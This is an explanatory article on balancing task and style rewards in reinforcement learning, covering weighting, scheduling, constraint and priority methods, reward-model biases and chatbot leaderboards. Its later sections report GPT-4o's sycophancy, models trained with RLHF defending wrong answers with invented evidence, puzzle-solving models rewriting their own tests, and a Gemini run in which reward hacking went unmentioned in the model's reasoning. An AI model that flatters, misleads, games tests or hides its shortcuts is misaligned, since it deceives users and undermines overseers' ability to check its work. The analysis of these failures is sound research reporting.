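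A small style weight is most likely to help when the style overlaps with the task and the policy is far from its best. Once the policy is nearly optimal for the task, any further gain in style probably reduces task reward.

### Changing the weight during training

The weight does not have to stay fixed. The Microsoft team raised and lowered it according to how well its agent was doing. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, instead follow a timetable. Their method, ALIGN-GAP, starts with a game agent that is already good at the task and moves it gradually to a learned style reward:

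$$R=(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{style}}$$

Here $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, usually linearly, over the course of a million training steps. The style reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model trained to score clips in the desired style higher than clips of the original agent. Liu and colleagues also subtract the score that the original agent's actions would receive in the same states, so the agent earns no style reward for habits it already has.

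The timetable exists because a sudden change of reward can make an agent forget what it knows. One test used a simulated two-legged runner and a style that weighted forward movement ten times as heavily as usual, which hardly conflicts with running. The example runner in that style had a task return of 105. When the researchers simply replaced the task reward with the style model, the agent's return fell to about zero. With ALIGN-GAP, the agent's return was within one point of the example's.

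ALIGN-GAP matched the desired style best in 10 of 12 combinations of body and style. Without the gradual change, it ranked between third and eighth out of nine methods. The pace of the change seemed to matter much less. On the runner, a linear schedule did about as well as one that reached $\alpha=0.63$ after a fifth of the training.

The "human" players in these 12 tests were trained programs, each with its own weights for staying upright, moving forward and saving effort. Ten recorded runs by one of these programs are probably more consistent than ten runs by a person, so the method may need more data from real players.

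A timetable also doesn't determine how much task return to give up. At the end, $\alpha$ is 1 and the objective no longer includes the task reward. For one style that gave no credit for moving forward, the runner's task return fell from 103 to about 1, which was the intended result. A designer who wants a balance has to stop the timetable at some $\alpha$ below 1, which is the same as choosing a fixed weight of $w=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. With the three delivery policies, the best choice would still jump from hurried to gentle at $\alpha=0.375$.

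### Letting the user set the weights

If people want different balances between style and task reward, a developer can let them choose. During training, the program draws new weights for every run and gives them to the policy as an input. The policy learns to behave differently for different weights, so a user can adjust them after training.

Such a slider is useful only if it changes what the user wants changed and little else. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, examined whether this depends on where in training the program combines the objectives. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk with five adjustable styles: low energy use, arm swing, foot height, step width and smoothness. The five style weights always summed to 1. The task of walking in a given direction at a given speed had a fixed weight of 0.3.

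Each training step uses rewards to update the policy in stages. A second network, the critic, predicts the return, and an action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. The training algorithm, PPO, then limits how much one update can gain from changing the action's probability. The researchers compared four places to combine the objectives.

| Place | What the program does |
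|---|---|
| Reward | Adds up the weighted rewards and learns from the total with one critic |
| Advantage | Keeps a critic for each objective and adds up the weighted advantages |
| Loss | Also applies PPO's limit to each objective separately before adding |
| Gradient (PCGrad) | Computes a separate update for each objective, removes the parts that work against each other, then adds |

Developers already use more than one of these. *SSR* (2026), a humanoid controller, uses a weighted sum of advantages, with weights of 1 for movement, 0.25 for foot placement and 0.2 for style.

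To test a slider, Huang and colleagues moved one style's weight through 15 settings from 0.05 to 0.95 and shrank the other four weights in proportion. They defined response as how steeply that style's own score rose, leakage as the average change in the other four scores, and selectivity as response divided by leakage. A fourth measure, coverage, is how wide a range of trade-offs the policy could reach. They ran the experiment in two software frameworks, ProtoMotions and MimicKit, with three training runs for each method.

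| Framework and place | Response | Leakage | Selectivity | Coverage | Task score | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, reward | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.316 | 0.761 | 7.4% |
| ProtoMotions, advantage | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.109 | 0.409 | 8.0% |
| ProtoMotions, loss | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.103 | 0.414 | 7.9% |
| ProtoMotions, gradient | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 0.104 | 0.393 | 8.4% |
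| MimicKit, reward | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.238 | 0.870 | 0.34% |
| MimicKit, advantage | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.298 | 0.865 | 0.25% |
| MimicKit, loss | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 | 0.290 | 0.858 | 0.32% |

In both frameworks, combining the objectives early gave the strongest response and the most leakage, although the difference in response was small in MimicKit. The other rankings did not carry over. Early combination had about three times the coverage of the later methods in ProtoMotions and the lowest coverage in MimicKit. It nearly doubled the task score in ProtoMotions but made almost no difference to it in MimicKit. (The two frameworks count falls differently, so those percentages are comparable only within a framework.)

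Individual sliders can have a practical problem that the averages don't show. In ProtoMotions, the smoothness slider did almost nothing when the program combined advantages. Its response was 0.009, and a higher setting gave a smoother walk only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With early combination its response was 0.165, but the other styles changed by 0.375 on average, so a user who asked for a smoother walk would have noticed the side effects more than the smoothness.

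Some of this leakage is deliberate. The weights have to add up to 1, so raising the weight on smoothness lowers the weight on arm swing, and the resulting change in arm swing is part of the request. The styles are also physically connected, so no training method can make them fully independent. For example, a robot that swings its arms less will probably use less energy.

Huang and colleagues suggest that keeping the objectives separate for longer stops one from dominating the others. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. With perfect critics, adding rewards and adding advantages would give identical updates, because the advantage of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the advantages. The differences must therefore come from how the critics learn or from software details, which would also help explain why the two frameworks disagree.

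Two further tests gave mixed support. When the MimicKit humanoid had to keep changing direction, combining at a later stage again caused less leakage. In a driving simulator with nine adjustable objectives, combining advantages gave by far the strongest response but leaked slightly more than combining rewards. Combining losses leaked least. All the sliders were weak in the simulator, where the strongest average response was 0.026, about a twentieth of the MimicKit figures.

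A developer choosing between these methods would have to test them on the actual robot, preferably with the people who will use it. Huang and colleagues measured every style with a formula, so their results do not show whether a user would notice a change or like it.

The sliders also have the same gaps as the weighted sum. With only the three delivery policies available, an ideally trained robot would stay hurried until the style slider reached 0.6, then switch to gentle. In practice, many more intermediate behaviours are usually available, and in MimicKit a higher setting gave a higher style score in more than nine out of ten comparisons.

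The task's weight was fixed in this experiment, so users could not lower it. That gives the task some protection, but the five styles together still had more than three times its weight. Walking in the right direction benefits the humanoid only while it earns more reward than the style the humanoid would have to give up.

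## Giving the task or the style first claim

A weight sets how much task return a gain in style is worth, but people often want one of the two to take priority. A delivery company may want a robot to move gracefully only if it still does its job about as well as it can. An animator may want a zombie to shuffle, no matter how long it takes to cross the room.

A designer can express such an order by setting a minimum score for one objective and maximising the other. For example, a minimum task score of 7 selects the middling delivery policy (7 for task, 4 for style), which no weighting of the two scores could select. The gentle policy (4 for task, 10 for style) falls below the minimum, and the hurried policy (10 for task, 0 for style) scores lower on style.

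### A floor based on the robot's own best

For most robots, nobody knows in advance what task return is possible, so it is hard to say where the floor should be. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, take the number from the robot itself. Their method, ConsMimic, trains robots to imitate demonstrations that don't quite fit the task. It looks for the policy that solves

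$$\max_\pi\;J_{\text{style}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)\ge\alpha\,J^*_{\text{task}}$$

where $J^*_{\text{task}}$ is the best achievable task return and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the designer chooses. With $\alpha=0.9$, the robot may give up a tenth of its best task return for the sake of style.

If the estimate of $J^*_{\text{task}}$ is too high, no policy can meet the floor, and if it is too low, the robot gives up more of the task than the designer intended. ConsMimic therefore starts by training the policy on the task reward alone and uses its average return after this warm-up as the first estimate. The estimate rises if the policy later does better, but never falls. With the floor at 90% of the estimate, a robot that reached 100 in the warm-up would have a floor of 90, which would rise to 99 if imitation then helped it reach 110. The floor should stay within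 reach because the robot has already achieved these returns, though one lucky measurement would raise it permanently.

To enforce the floor, the method uses a multiplier $\lambda$, which is never negative, and maximises

$$J_{\text{style}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\big[J_{\text{task}}(\pi)-\alpha J^*_{\text{task}}\big]$$

The program raises $\lambda$ when the task return drops below the floor, so that the task counts for more, and lowers it when the return is above the floor, which gives style more relative weight. At any moment the objective is still a weighted sum, with a style weight of $1/\lambda$, but the designer no longer has to guess the weight.

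Two critics predict the task and style returns separately. The program can then compare the task return with its floor, and it can put the two advantages on the same scale before mixing them:

$$A=\sigma(\lambda)\,A_{\text{task}}+\big(1-\sigma(\lambda)\big)\,A_{\text{style}},\qquad \sigma(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda}}$$

At $\lambda=0$, task and style each get half the weight, and at $\lambda=2$ the task gets 88%. Since $\lambda$ can't be negative, the task never gets less than half. Wen and colleagues use this bounded mixture because it makes training more stable, though it is less mathematically exact.

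### ConsMimic against fixed weights

The researchers tested ConsMimic on six simulated tasks with demonstrations that poorly matched the task. A robot arm had to reach a point efficiently, but its demonstrations followed a wavy path. A four-legged robot called ANYmal had to walk forwards in one task and sideways in another, but its recordings mostly showed forward trotting. A humanoid had to cross flat ground, stairs and stepping stones, using motion recorded on flat ground. The researchers compared ConsMimic with policies trained on the task alone, or with style fixed at 20% or 50% of the total weight.

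The policy with 50% style imitated the demonstrations most closely, but it failed on the stairs and the stepping stones. Some steps were 27 centimetres high, and a walk recorded on flat ground doesn't lift the feet that high. ConsMimic earned about as much task reward as the policy trained on the task alone, and it imitated the demonstrations better than any other policy that could do the tasks.

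Wen and colleagues tried only two fixed weights, so another might have done as well. They also had to choose $\alpha$ for each robot, using 0.9 for the arm and the humanoid and 0.7 for ANYmal. The advantage of $\alpha$ is that its meaning is clear before training starts. On the arm, $\alpha=1$ produced a direct movement that ignored the demonstrations. At 0.9 the arm partly copied the wave, and at 0.8 it copied the wave fully and still met its floor.

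The team then tested the forward-walking policy on a real ANYmal, which had to go forwards at 2 metres per second and return at the same speed, eight times. Compared with the task-only policy, ConsMimic reduced average mechanical work by 14.5%, from 1,337 to 1,143 joules. The average time a foot spent in the air rose from 0.28 to 0.37 seconds, which fits a livelier trot. The work figures varied a lot, with standard deviations of 515 and 450 joules, so eight rounds are fairly weak evidence of the exact saving.

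The task reward already included a small penalty for power use, yet the robot used less energy when it also imitated a trot. The demonstrations may have led it to a gait it hadn't found by itself. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish useful habits in the demonstrations from harmful ones. It only limits how much the harmful ones can reduce the task return.

### The coin toss

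The middling policy won under the task floor of 7 because there were only three policies to choose from. If the robot can toss a fair coin to choose between the hurried and gentle policies, it averages 7 for task and 5 for style, which meets the floor and beats the middling policy on style.

Many constrained problems have solutions of this kind. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves a general version for long-run averages, in which the best policy can pick a deterministic policy at random at the start and then follow it. The number of deterministic policies it needs to pick from is at most one more than the number of constraints it only just meets. With a single floor, it needs at most two, and it can pick them with unequal probabilities. With a floor of 8, the robot should hurry on two deliveries out of three, for an average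 style of 3.3. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the only best policy is an even split between two actions.

The multiplier leads to the same place. With a floor of 7, the three policies have these totals:

| Policy | Total | At $\lambda=1$ | At $\lambda=5/3$ | At $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | $0+3\lambda$ | 3 | 5 | 6 |
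| Middling | $4+0$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gentle | $10-3\lambda$ | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The middling policy never has the highest total. A trainer that always found the best policy would choose gentle while $\lambda$ was low. Gentle falls below the floor, so $\lambda$ would rise past 5/3, the trainer would switch to hurried, and $\lambda$ would sink again. The trainer's average over time would approach the coin toss, and its final policy would depend on when training stopped. Real networks change more gradually, and robots usually have many intermediate behaviours available, so the swings should be milder.

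The coin-tossing robot has the better averages, but none of its deliveries is close to them. Half score 0 for style, and the other half score 4 for the task, well below the floor, which the robot meets only on average. Someone who watched only one delivery would misjudge the policy, because they would see either a rough robot or a slow, graceful one.

An average suits quantities that add up across runs, such as the electricity a fleet of robots uses, but it is a poor measure of style when people care about each encounter. One remedy is to apply the floor to every run. This rules out the gentle policy, and tossing a coin between the other two only lowers the style score, so the middling policy is best. Reporting the worst tenth of runs next to the average would also reveal the coin toss.

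Requiring a deterministic policy is a less reliable remedy. According to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024), such policies can be suboptimal in problems with finitely many states and actions, but they are sufficient in continuous problems under an added assumption. Even then, a deterministic robot could still hurry on half its deliveries, for example by using tiny variations in its starting position in place of a coin flip.

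### Style first

Petitbois and colleagues instead put style first for the runners and humanoids they trained from recordings. Ideally, they would find every policy that matches the requested style as well as possible and choose the one with the highest task return, but finding them all is not feasible. They also decided against a style floor because styles differ in difficulty, so a floor that suits one would be wrong for another. With only recordings to learn from, errors in the estimated returns could also disrupt the multiplier.

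Their algorithm, SCIQL, uses a gate instead. It scores each recorded action by

$$\xi=A_{\text{style}}+\sigma(A_{\text{style}})\,A_{\text{task}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in ConsMimic. The style advantage counts in full. The task advantage counts almost fully when the action is good for the style and hardly at all when the action is bad for it.

| Recorded action | Style advantage | Task advantage | Plain sum | Gated score |
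|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the style, no gain on the task | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps the style, some gain on the task | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.73 |
| Breaks the style, large gain on the task | −2 | 4 | 2 | −1.52 |

The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, giving much more weight to those with high scores. The last two actions would score the same under a plain sum, but the gate gives a much higher score to the one that keeps the style. The gate never closes completely, so a task advantage of 17 would still outweigh the style advantage of −2. The researchers can make that unlikely by rescaling the two advantages to a similar size.

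They compared this gate with training for style alone and with a reversed gate that puts the task first. Each cell below gives the style score, then the task score, both out of 100.

| Test | Style only | Style first | Task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a circle | 74.6, 6.6 | 71.6, 68.6 | 47.9, 89.1 |
| Two-legged runner, styles change within a recording | 78.9, 50.6 | 77.8, 58.0 | 41.8, 84.6 |
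| Two-legged runner, recordings cut into short clips | 78.0, 47.0 | 60.8, 70.0 | 33.8, 80.4 |
| Humanoid that starts standing | 99.6, 19.1 | 99.6, 31.7 | 99.5, 36.5 |
| Humanoid that starts lying down | 83.5, 11.0 | 90.8, 15.9 | 33.3, 41.0 |

In most of the tests, the gate raised the task score with little or no loss in style. The gain was largest for the circle, where most of the lost task performance was unrelated to the style. For the humanoid that started standing, the order barely mattered because the only styles were a high head and a low head, and it could move fast with either. For the humanoid that started on its back, the order mattered a great deal. The task-first policy scored 33.3 for style, the same as a policy that behaved the same way whatever people asked for, because each request had three possible labels.

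The short clips are the exception. When the request was for a certain speed, the style score fell from 96.3 to 47.6 once the task reward counted. These clips came from longer recordings on which the same gate kept the speed score at 95.6, so the conflict between speed and task was the same in both tests. How well the gate protects style depends on the algorithm's estimates of the advantages. These may be less accurate when the clips are short, which probably explains the drop.

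### When exact ties are rare

In a strict lexicographic order that puts the task first, style counts only when the task returns are exactly equal. That would change nothing for the cup-carrying arm. Each increase in smoothness lowers its return slightly, for a total loss of 0.0144, so the returns never tie and the jerkiest arm would still win.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives a general definition that allows for near-ties. Among all policies whose task return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the one with the most style is chosen. With $\varepsilon=0.015$, the arm could be perfectly smooth. With $\varepsilon=0.0074$, it could follow a policy with a smoothness of about 5, a policy that no fixed weight would select.

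One family of their algorithms applies the tolerance to single decisions. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose predicted task return is within $\tau$ of the best, and picks the most stylish of them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the same rule and drops the tolerance for the last objective, since nothing comes after it. Small concessions can add up over a run. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once training has settled, the total loss on the first objective is at most

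$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss over a whole delivery could reach 100 times the tolerance for one decision. To be sure of losing no more than 0.015 in total, the arm could give up only 0.00015 at each step.

Their other family of algorithms improves the policy on the first objective, then on the second, with a multiplier that holds the first close to the level it has reached. In effect, this sets a task floor during training, much as ConsMimic does. One reason they give for preferring this approach to ordinary constraints is that they don't need to know the attainable level in advance.

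Skalse and colleagues put safety first and reward second in their experiments, and two of the results show how a strict order can go wrong. In a grid with dangerous squares, one agent was the safest but earned no reward. At a busy road junction, avoiding collisions was so hard that every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, yet the agents still learned to collect more reward for reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. It may be harmless when the task comes first and style second, since a robot that fails at its task would still move in the preferred style, but it is much less reassuring when the agent keeps getting better at reaching its destination without learning to avoid crashes.

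A natural use of this order is to put reaching a goal ahead of taking a pleasant route. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show that a common method fails at this. The method treats an action as good enough for the task if its predicted return reaches a threshold. Suppose the only task reward comes at the goal and the threshold equals that reward. With discounting, the predicted return stays below the threshold until the last step, so the agent chooses its actions for the task alone and ignores the route. Without discounting, every action is good enough because the agent could still reach the goal later, so nothing makes it go there.

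Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust each style update so that it doesn't conflict with the task. In the maze where the older method failed, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In a maze with the priorities reversed, 7 of 10 did. Both mazes are small grids, so the method needs more work before anyone should rely on it for a robot.

### Correct first, then well reasoned

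Exact ties are common when the task score is only right or wrong. All the correct answers to a problem tie, and a second score can choose between them. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, do this with a process reward model, a network that scores the steps of a model's reasoning. They rank the answers in a group by correctness, then by this score, and turn the rank $\rho$ into an advantage:

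$$A=2-(\rho-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The best answer gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced. Answers that tie on both scores share their average rank.

In this example, a group has six responses, three of them correct. The last column shows what the result would be under GRPO if the reward were a weighted sum with 0.2 on correctness and 0.8 on reasoning.

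| Answer | Correct | Reasoning score | Rank | G3PO advantage | Weighted-sum advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.80 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| B | Yes | 0.60 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| C | Yes | 0.30 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.82 |
| D | No | 0.95 | 4 | −0.4 | 0.96 |
| E | No | 0.50 | 5.5 | −1.6 | −1.04 |
| F | No | 0.50 | 5.5 | −1.6 | −1.04 |

Answer D has the best-looking reasoning but the wrong result. The weighted sum makes D more likely and the correct answer C less likely, while G3PO does the reverse. VARL instead uses a multiplied reward, which also keeps a wrong answer from scoring higher than a correct one.

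Pronesti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in several ways and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.0% |
| Correctness only | 37.4% |
| Weighted sum, 0.2 on correctness | 36.0% |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 on correctness | 37.5% |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 on correctness | 39.5% |
| Both scores rescaled separately, then added | 37.6% |
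| G3PO | 42.1% |

G3PO beat every weighted sum on every benchmark. Compared with training on correctness alone, it also raised average accuracy on medical questions from 62.7% to 65.2% and on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials from 57.7% to 59.5%. The mathematics results come from a single run of each method, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The researchers credit the gain to the strict priority of correctness, but their results leave room for doubt. If the reasoning score is between 0 and 1, any weight above 0.5 on correctness puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. The weighted sum with a correctness weight of 0.8 therefore ranked the answers in the same order as G3PO, yet it did 2.6 points worse. The even spacing of the ranks may explain that difference. One way to test this would be to keep the strict order but space the advantages by the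 size of the scores. Ranking the answers by the weighted sum would not test it, because that would reproduce G3PO exactly.

Even with strict priority, correctness may not have the larger effect on training. In the group of six, the weakest correct answer is 0.8 ahead of the best wrong one, while the three correct answers differ by up to 1.6. When all the answers in a group are correct, the reasoning score alone spreads them from +2 to −2. Developers who care about style may welcome this, since the model would learn nothing from such a group if only correctness were scored. But it also strongly rewards the model for whatever reasoning the scoring network rates highly.

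This became clearer when training ran three times as long. The average reasoning score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and the answers became nearly twice as long, while accuracy fell slightly, from 78.1% to 77.6%. With an equal weighted sum, the score rose more, from 0.65 to 0.91, and accuracy fell more, from 76.4% to 74.8%, so the ordering reduced the loss of accuracy but did not remove its cause.

A strict order also depends heavily on the checker. If the checker rejects a correct answer because of an unusual format, that answer ranks below every answer the checker accepts, no matter how good its reasoning is. A weighted sum would let the reasoning score make up for part of the checker's mistake.

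Designers can also get the order of priority wrong when they write it into a formula. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a method for training language models to propose research ideas, uses a checklist with five primary and four secondary items. An idea that meets at least four primary items earns one point for each primary item it meets and none for secondary items. Any other idea earns one point for each item it meets, primary or secondary. An idea that meets all nine items therefore earns 5, while one that misses two primary items but meets the other seven earns 7.

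### Who sets the floor

Tercan and Prabhu distinguish two ways of setting a minimum for task performance. A passenger can ask to arrive within 30 minutes, or for the trip to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time. The fixed limit is better when the number comes from outside, such as a train's departure time, and it doesn't depend on how good the driver is. But it may be impossible to meet, or so loose that the car goes slower than it needs to. The relative limit always leaves some room for style, but someone has to find the fastest time, and if that time comes from a badly trained robot, the limit will be too loose.

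A floor set as a fraction of the best return also has the weakness that it depends on where the reward scale starts. Suppose the best return is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, so the robot can give up 10 points. If a designer adds a bonus of 900 points to every run, this doesn't change how the policies rank, but the floor becomes 900 out of 1,000 and the robot can give up all of its original 100 points. If the best return were −100, the floor would be −90, which no policy could reach. Many robot rewards mix bonuses with penalties, so it is safer to state the allowed loss in concrete units, such as seconds or missed deliveries.

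A task floor suits jobs such as robot walking and deliveries, where a small loss in task performance hardly matters and people can say how much is acceptable. Strict priority for the task suits jobs with a clear pass or fail, such as fixing a bug, since an elegant fix that doesn't work is useless. Style should come first when it is most of what the person asked for. For example, sprinting would get a zombie character across a room sooner, but it would ruin the scene.

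If people need a minimum of both, a designer can set two floors, and their order matters only if no policy meets both. With the delivery robot, a task floor of 8 allows an average style of at most 3.3, so a style floor of 6 can't also be met. Tercan and Prabhu describe a procedure that adds the requirements one at a time, starting with the most important, until the next one can't be met. A company that put the task first would keep the task floor of 8 and get as much style as that allows, while one that put style first would keep the style floor of 6 and accept a task score of 6.4.

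## When style is rewarded at the expense of the task

A task floor or a strict order protects task performance only if something measures that performance. A reward model fitted to people's approval doesn't measure it separately from style, so a language model can raise its score by improving the presentation without improving weak content.

### How a visible cue takes over

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and has to choose between an answer of three plain sentences and one with headings, a bulleted list and a confident summary. Checking the facts would take a while, but the layout is visible at once, so they may go by the layout if they can't tell which answer is right. There is some sense in this, since people who know a subject often write fuller answers. But a reward model fitted to such choices learns that headings and length predict approval.

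A reward model can learn to favour formatting from very little data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately added this bias to the training data. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the two answers were identical except that one was in bold, and the bold one was labelled as better. Another 1.4% of pairs favoured lists in the same way. The resulting reward model preferred the bold version in 89.0% of tests and the list in 92.5%, whereas an unbiased model would be near 50%. So few pairs probably had such a large effect because they were consistent and little else in the data contradicted them.

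Real preference data contains many such cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several that a program can count: characters, line breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of the answer's words that also appear in the question.

Training then amplifies whatever the reward model has picked up. Let $x$ be the length of an answer, measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and suppose that lengths follow a bell curve. If the reward includes a term $ax$, the KL-regularised policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{ax/\beta}$:

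$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{ax/\beta}\;\propto\;e^{-(x-a/\beta)^2/2}$$

The distribution of answer lengths keeps its shape and moves to the right by $a/\beta$ standard deviations. With $a=0.25$, judges have only a weak preference for length, and choose an answer that is one standard deviation longer 56% of the time. But with $\beta=0.05$, the average answer after training is five standard deviations longer than before. Fewer than one in a million of the starting model's answers would have been that long.

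Scores from real reward models don't keep rising in a straight line, and developers can stop training early, so the actual growth is smaller. Still, length is unusually easy to change, because a model can lengthen nearly any answer, even when it can't make the answer correct.

Replacing the judge's overall impression with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, does not necessarily help. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), answers also grow longer when models train on rubrics with GRPO. In one set of rubrics it cites, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria. An answer that lists every possible side effect, for example, will probably include the one in the rubric. Criteria about things to avoid showed no such pattern.

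### Style control on chatbot leaderboards

Leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes show how strong these cues are in ordinary use. On the best known, LMArena (originally Chatbot Arena), people compare answers from two unnamed models. The data company Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). There, answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that loaded more slowly, perhaps because the wait suggested more thought.

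LMArena's founders tried to separate these effects from the quality of the answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains their method, style control. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength $s$ and fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. Style control adds four terms to the formula:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4\big)$$

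Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the formula for ConsMimic. The numbers $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold text, and each $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The differences are relative:

$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

where $f$ is the count for one answer. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The program rescales these numbers to a common unit and then estimates all the strengths and style effects together. A model's new strength describes how it would do against rivals whose answers had the same length and formatting.

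The effect of length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual in such rescaling, the effect of length is about the same as in the example with $a=0.25$. Even so, several models moved a long way in the ranking.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Controlling length | Controlling formatting | Controlling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
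| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two middle columns do not fully separate length from formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the estimated effect of lists more than tripled, from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the higher estimate included some of the effect of length.

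Developers can also tune a model to appeal to voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a chat version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that reached second place on LMArena. With style control it was fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and arranged to add Meta's publicly released version.

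Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to label each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When the ranking also adjusted for tone, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 fell and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A correction for tone would treat those insults as style, even though the users had asked for them.

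Length raises the same difficulty. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. When it does, style control removes some real quality along with the padding. Style also affected votes differently in search than in chat, so Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced in August 2025 that the search leaderboard would return to the ordinary formula.

### The flattering GPT-4o

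This kind of failure reached the public in April 2025 through an update to GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

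OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, a statement reproduced in a post on its forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

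Adding users' ratings to the main reward can lead training to favour flattery, even if the main reward is unchanged. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the frank answer totals 1.1 and the flattering one 1.25, so training favours the flattering answer.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for much the same reason. The model did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users in a comparison test seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released it. If a company uses the same kind of approval to train a model and to decide whether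 to release it, both steps can miss a fault that people enjoy in the moment.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. Users' saved memories may also have worsened the behaviour in some cases. The account is still plausible, and the company changed its procedures to match it, promising to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users like the model.

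### Persuasive errors and silent shortcuts

People can notice a flattering tone, but their approval can also reward faults that are much harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar result, in which models after RLHF defended wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or selectively chosen. People approved of the answers more, though the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

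In October 2026 Google described a related effect in a model's private working. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to that reasoning as well. (Reward hacking means earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task, as the puzzle-solving models did when they rewrote their own tests.)

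Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

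To combine these percentages, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that shortcuts then rose by 26%, as suspicious features did.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts the model did not mention | 11 | 46 |
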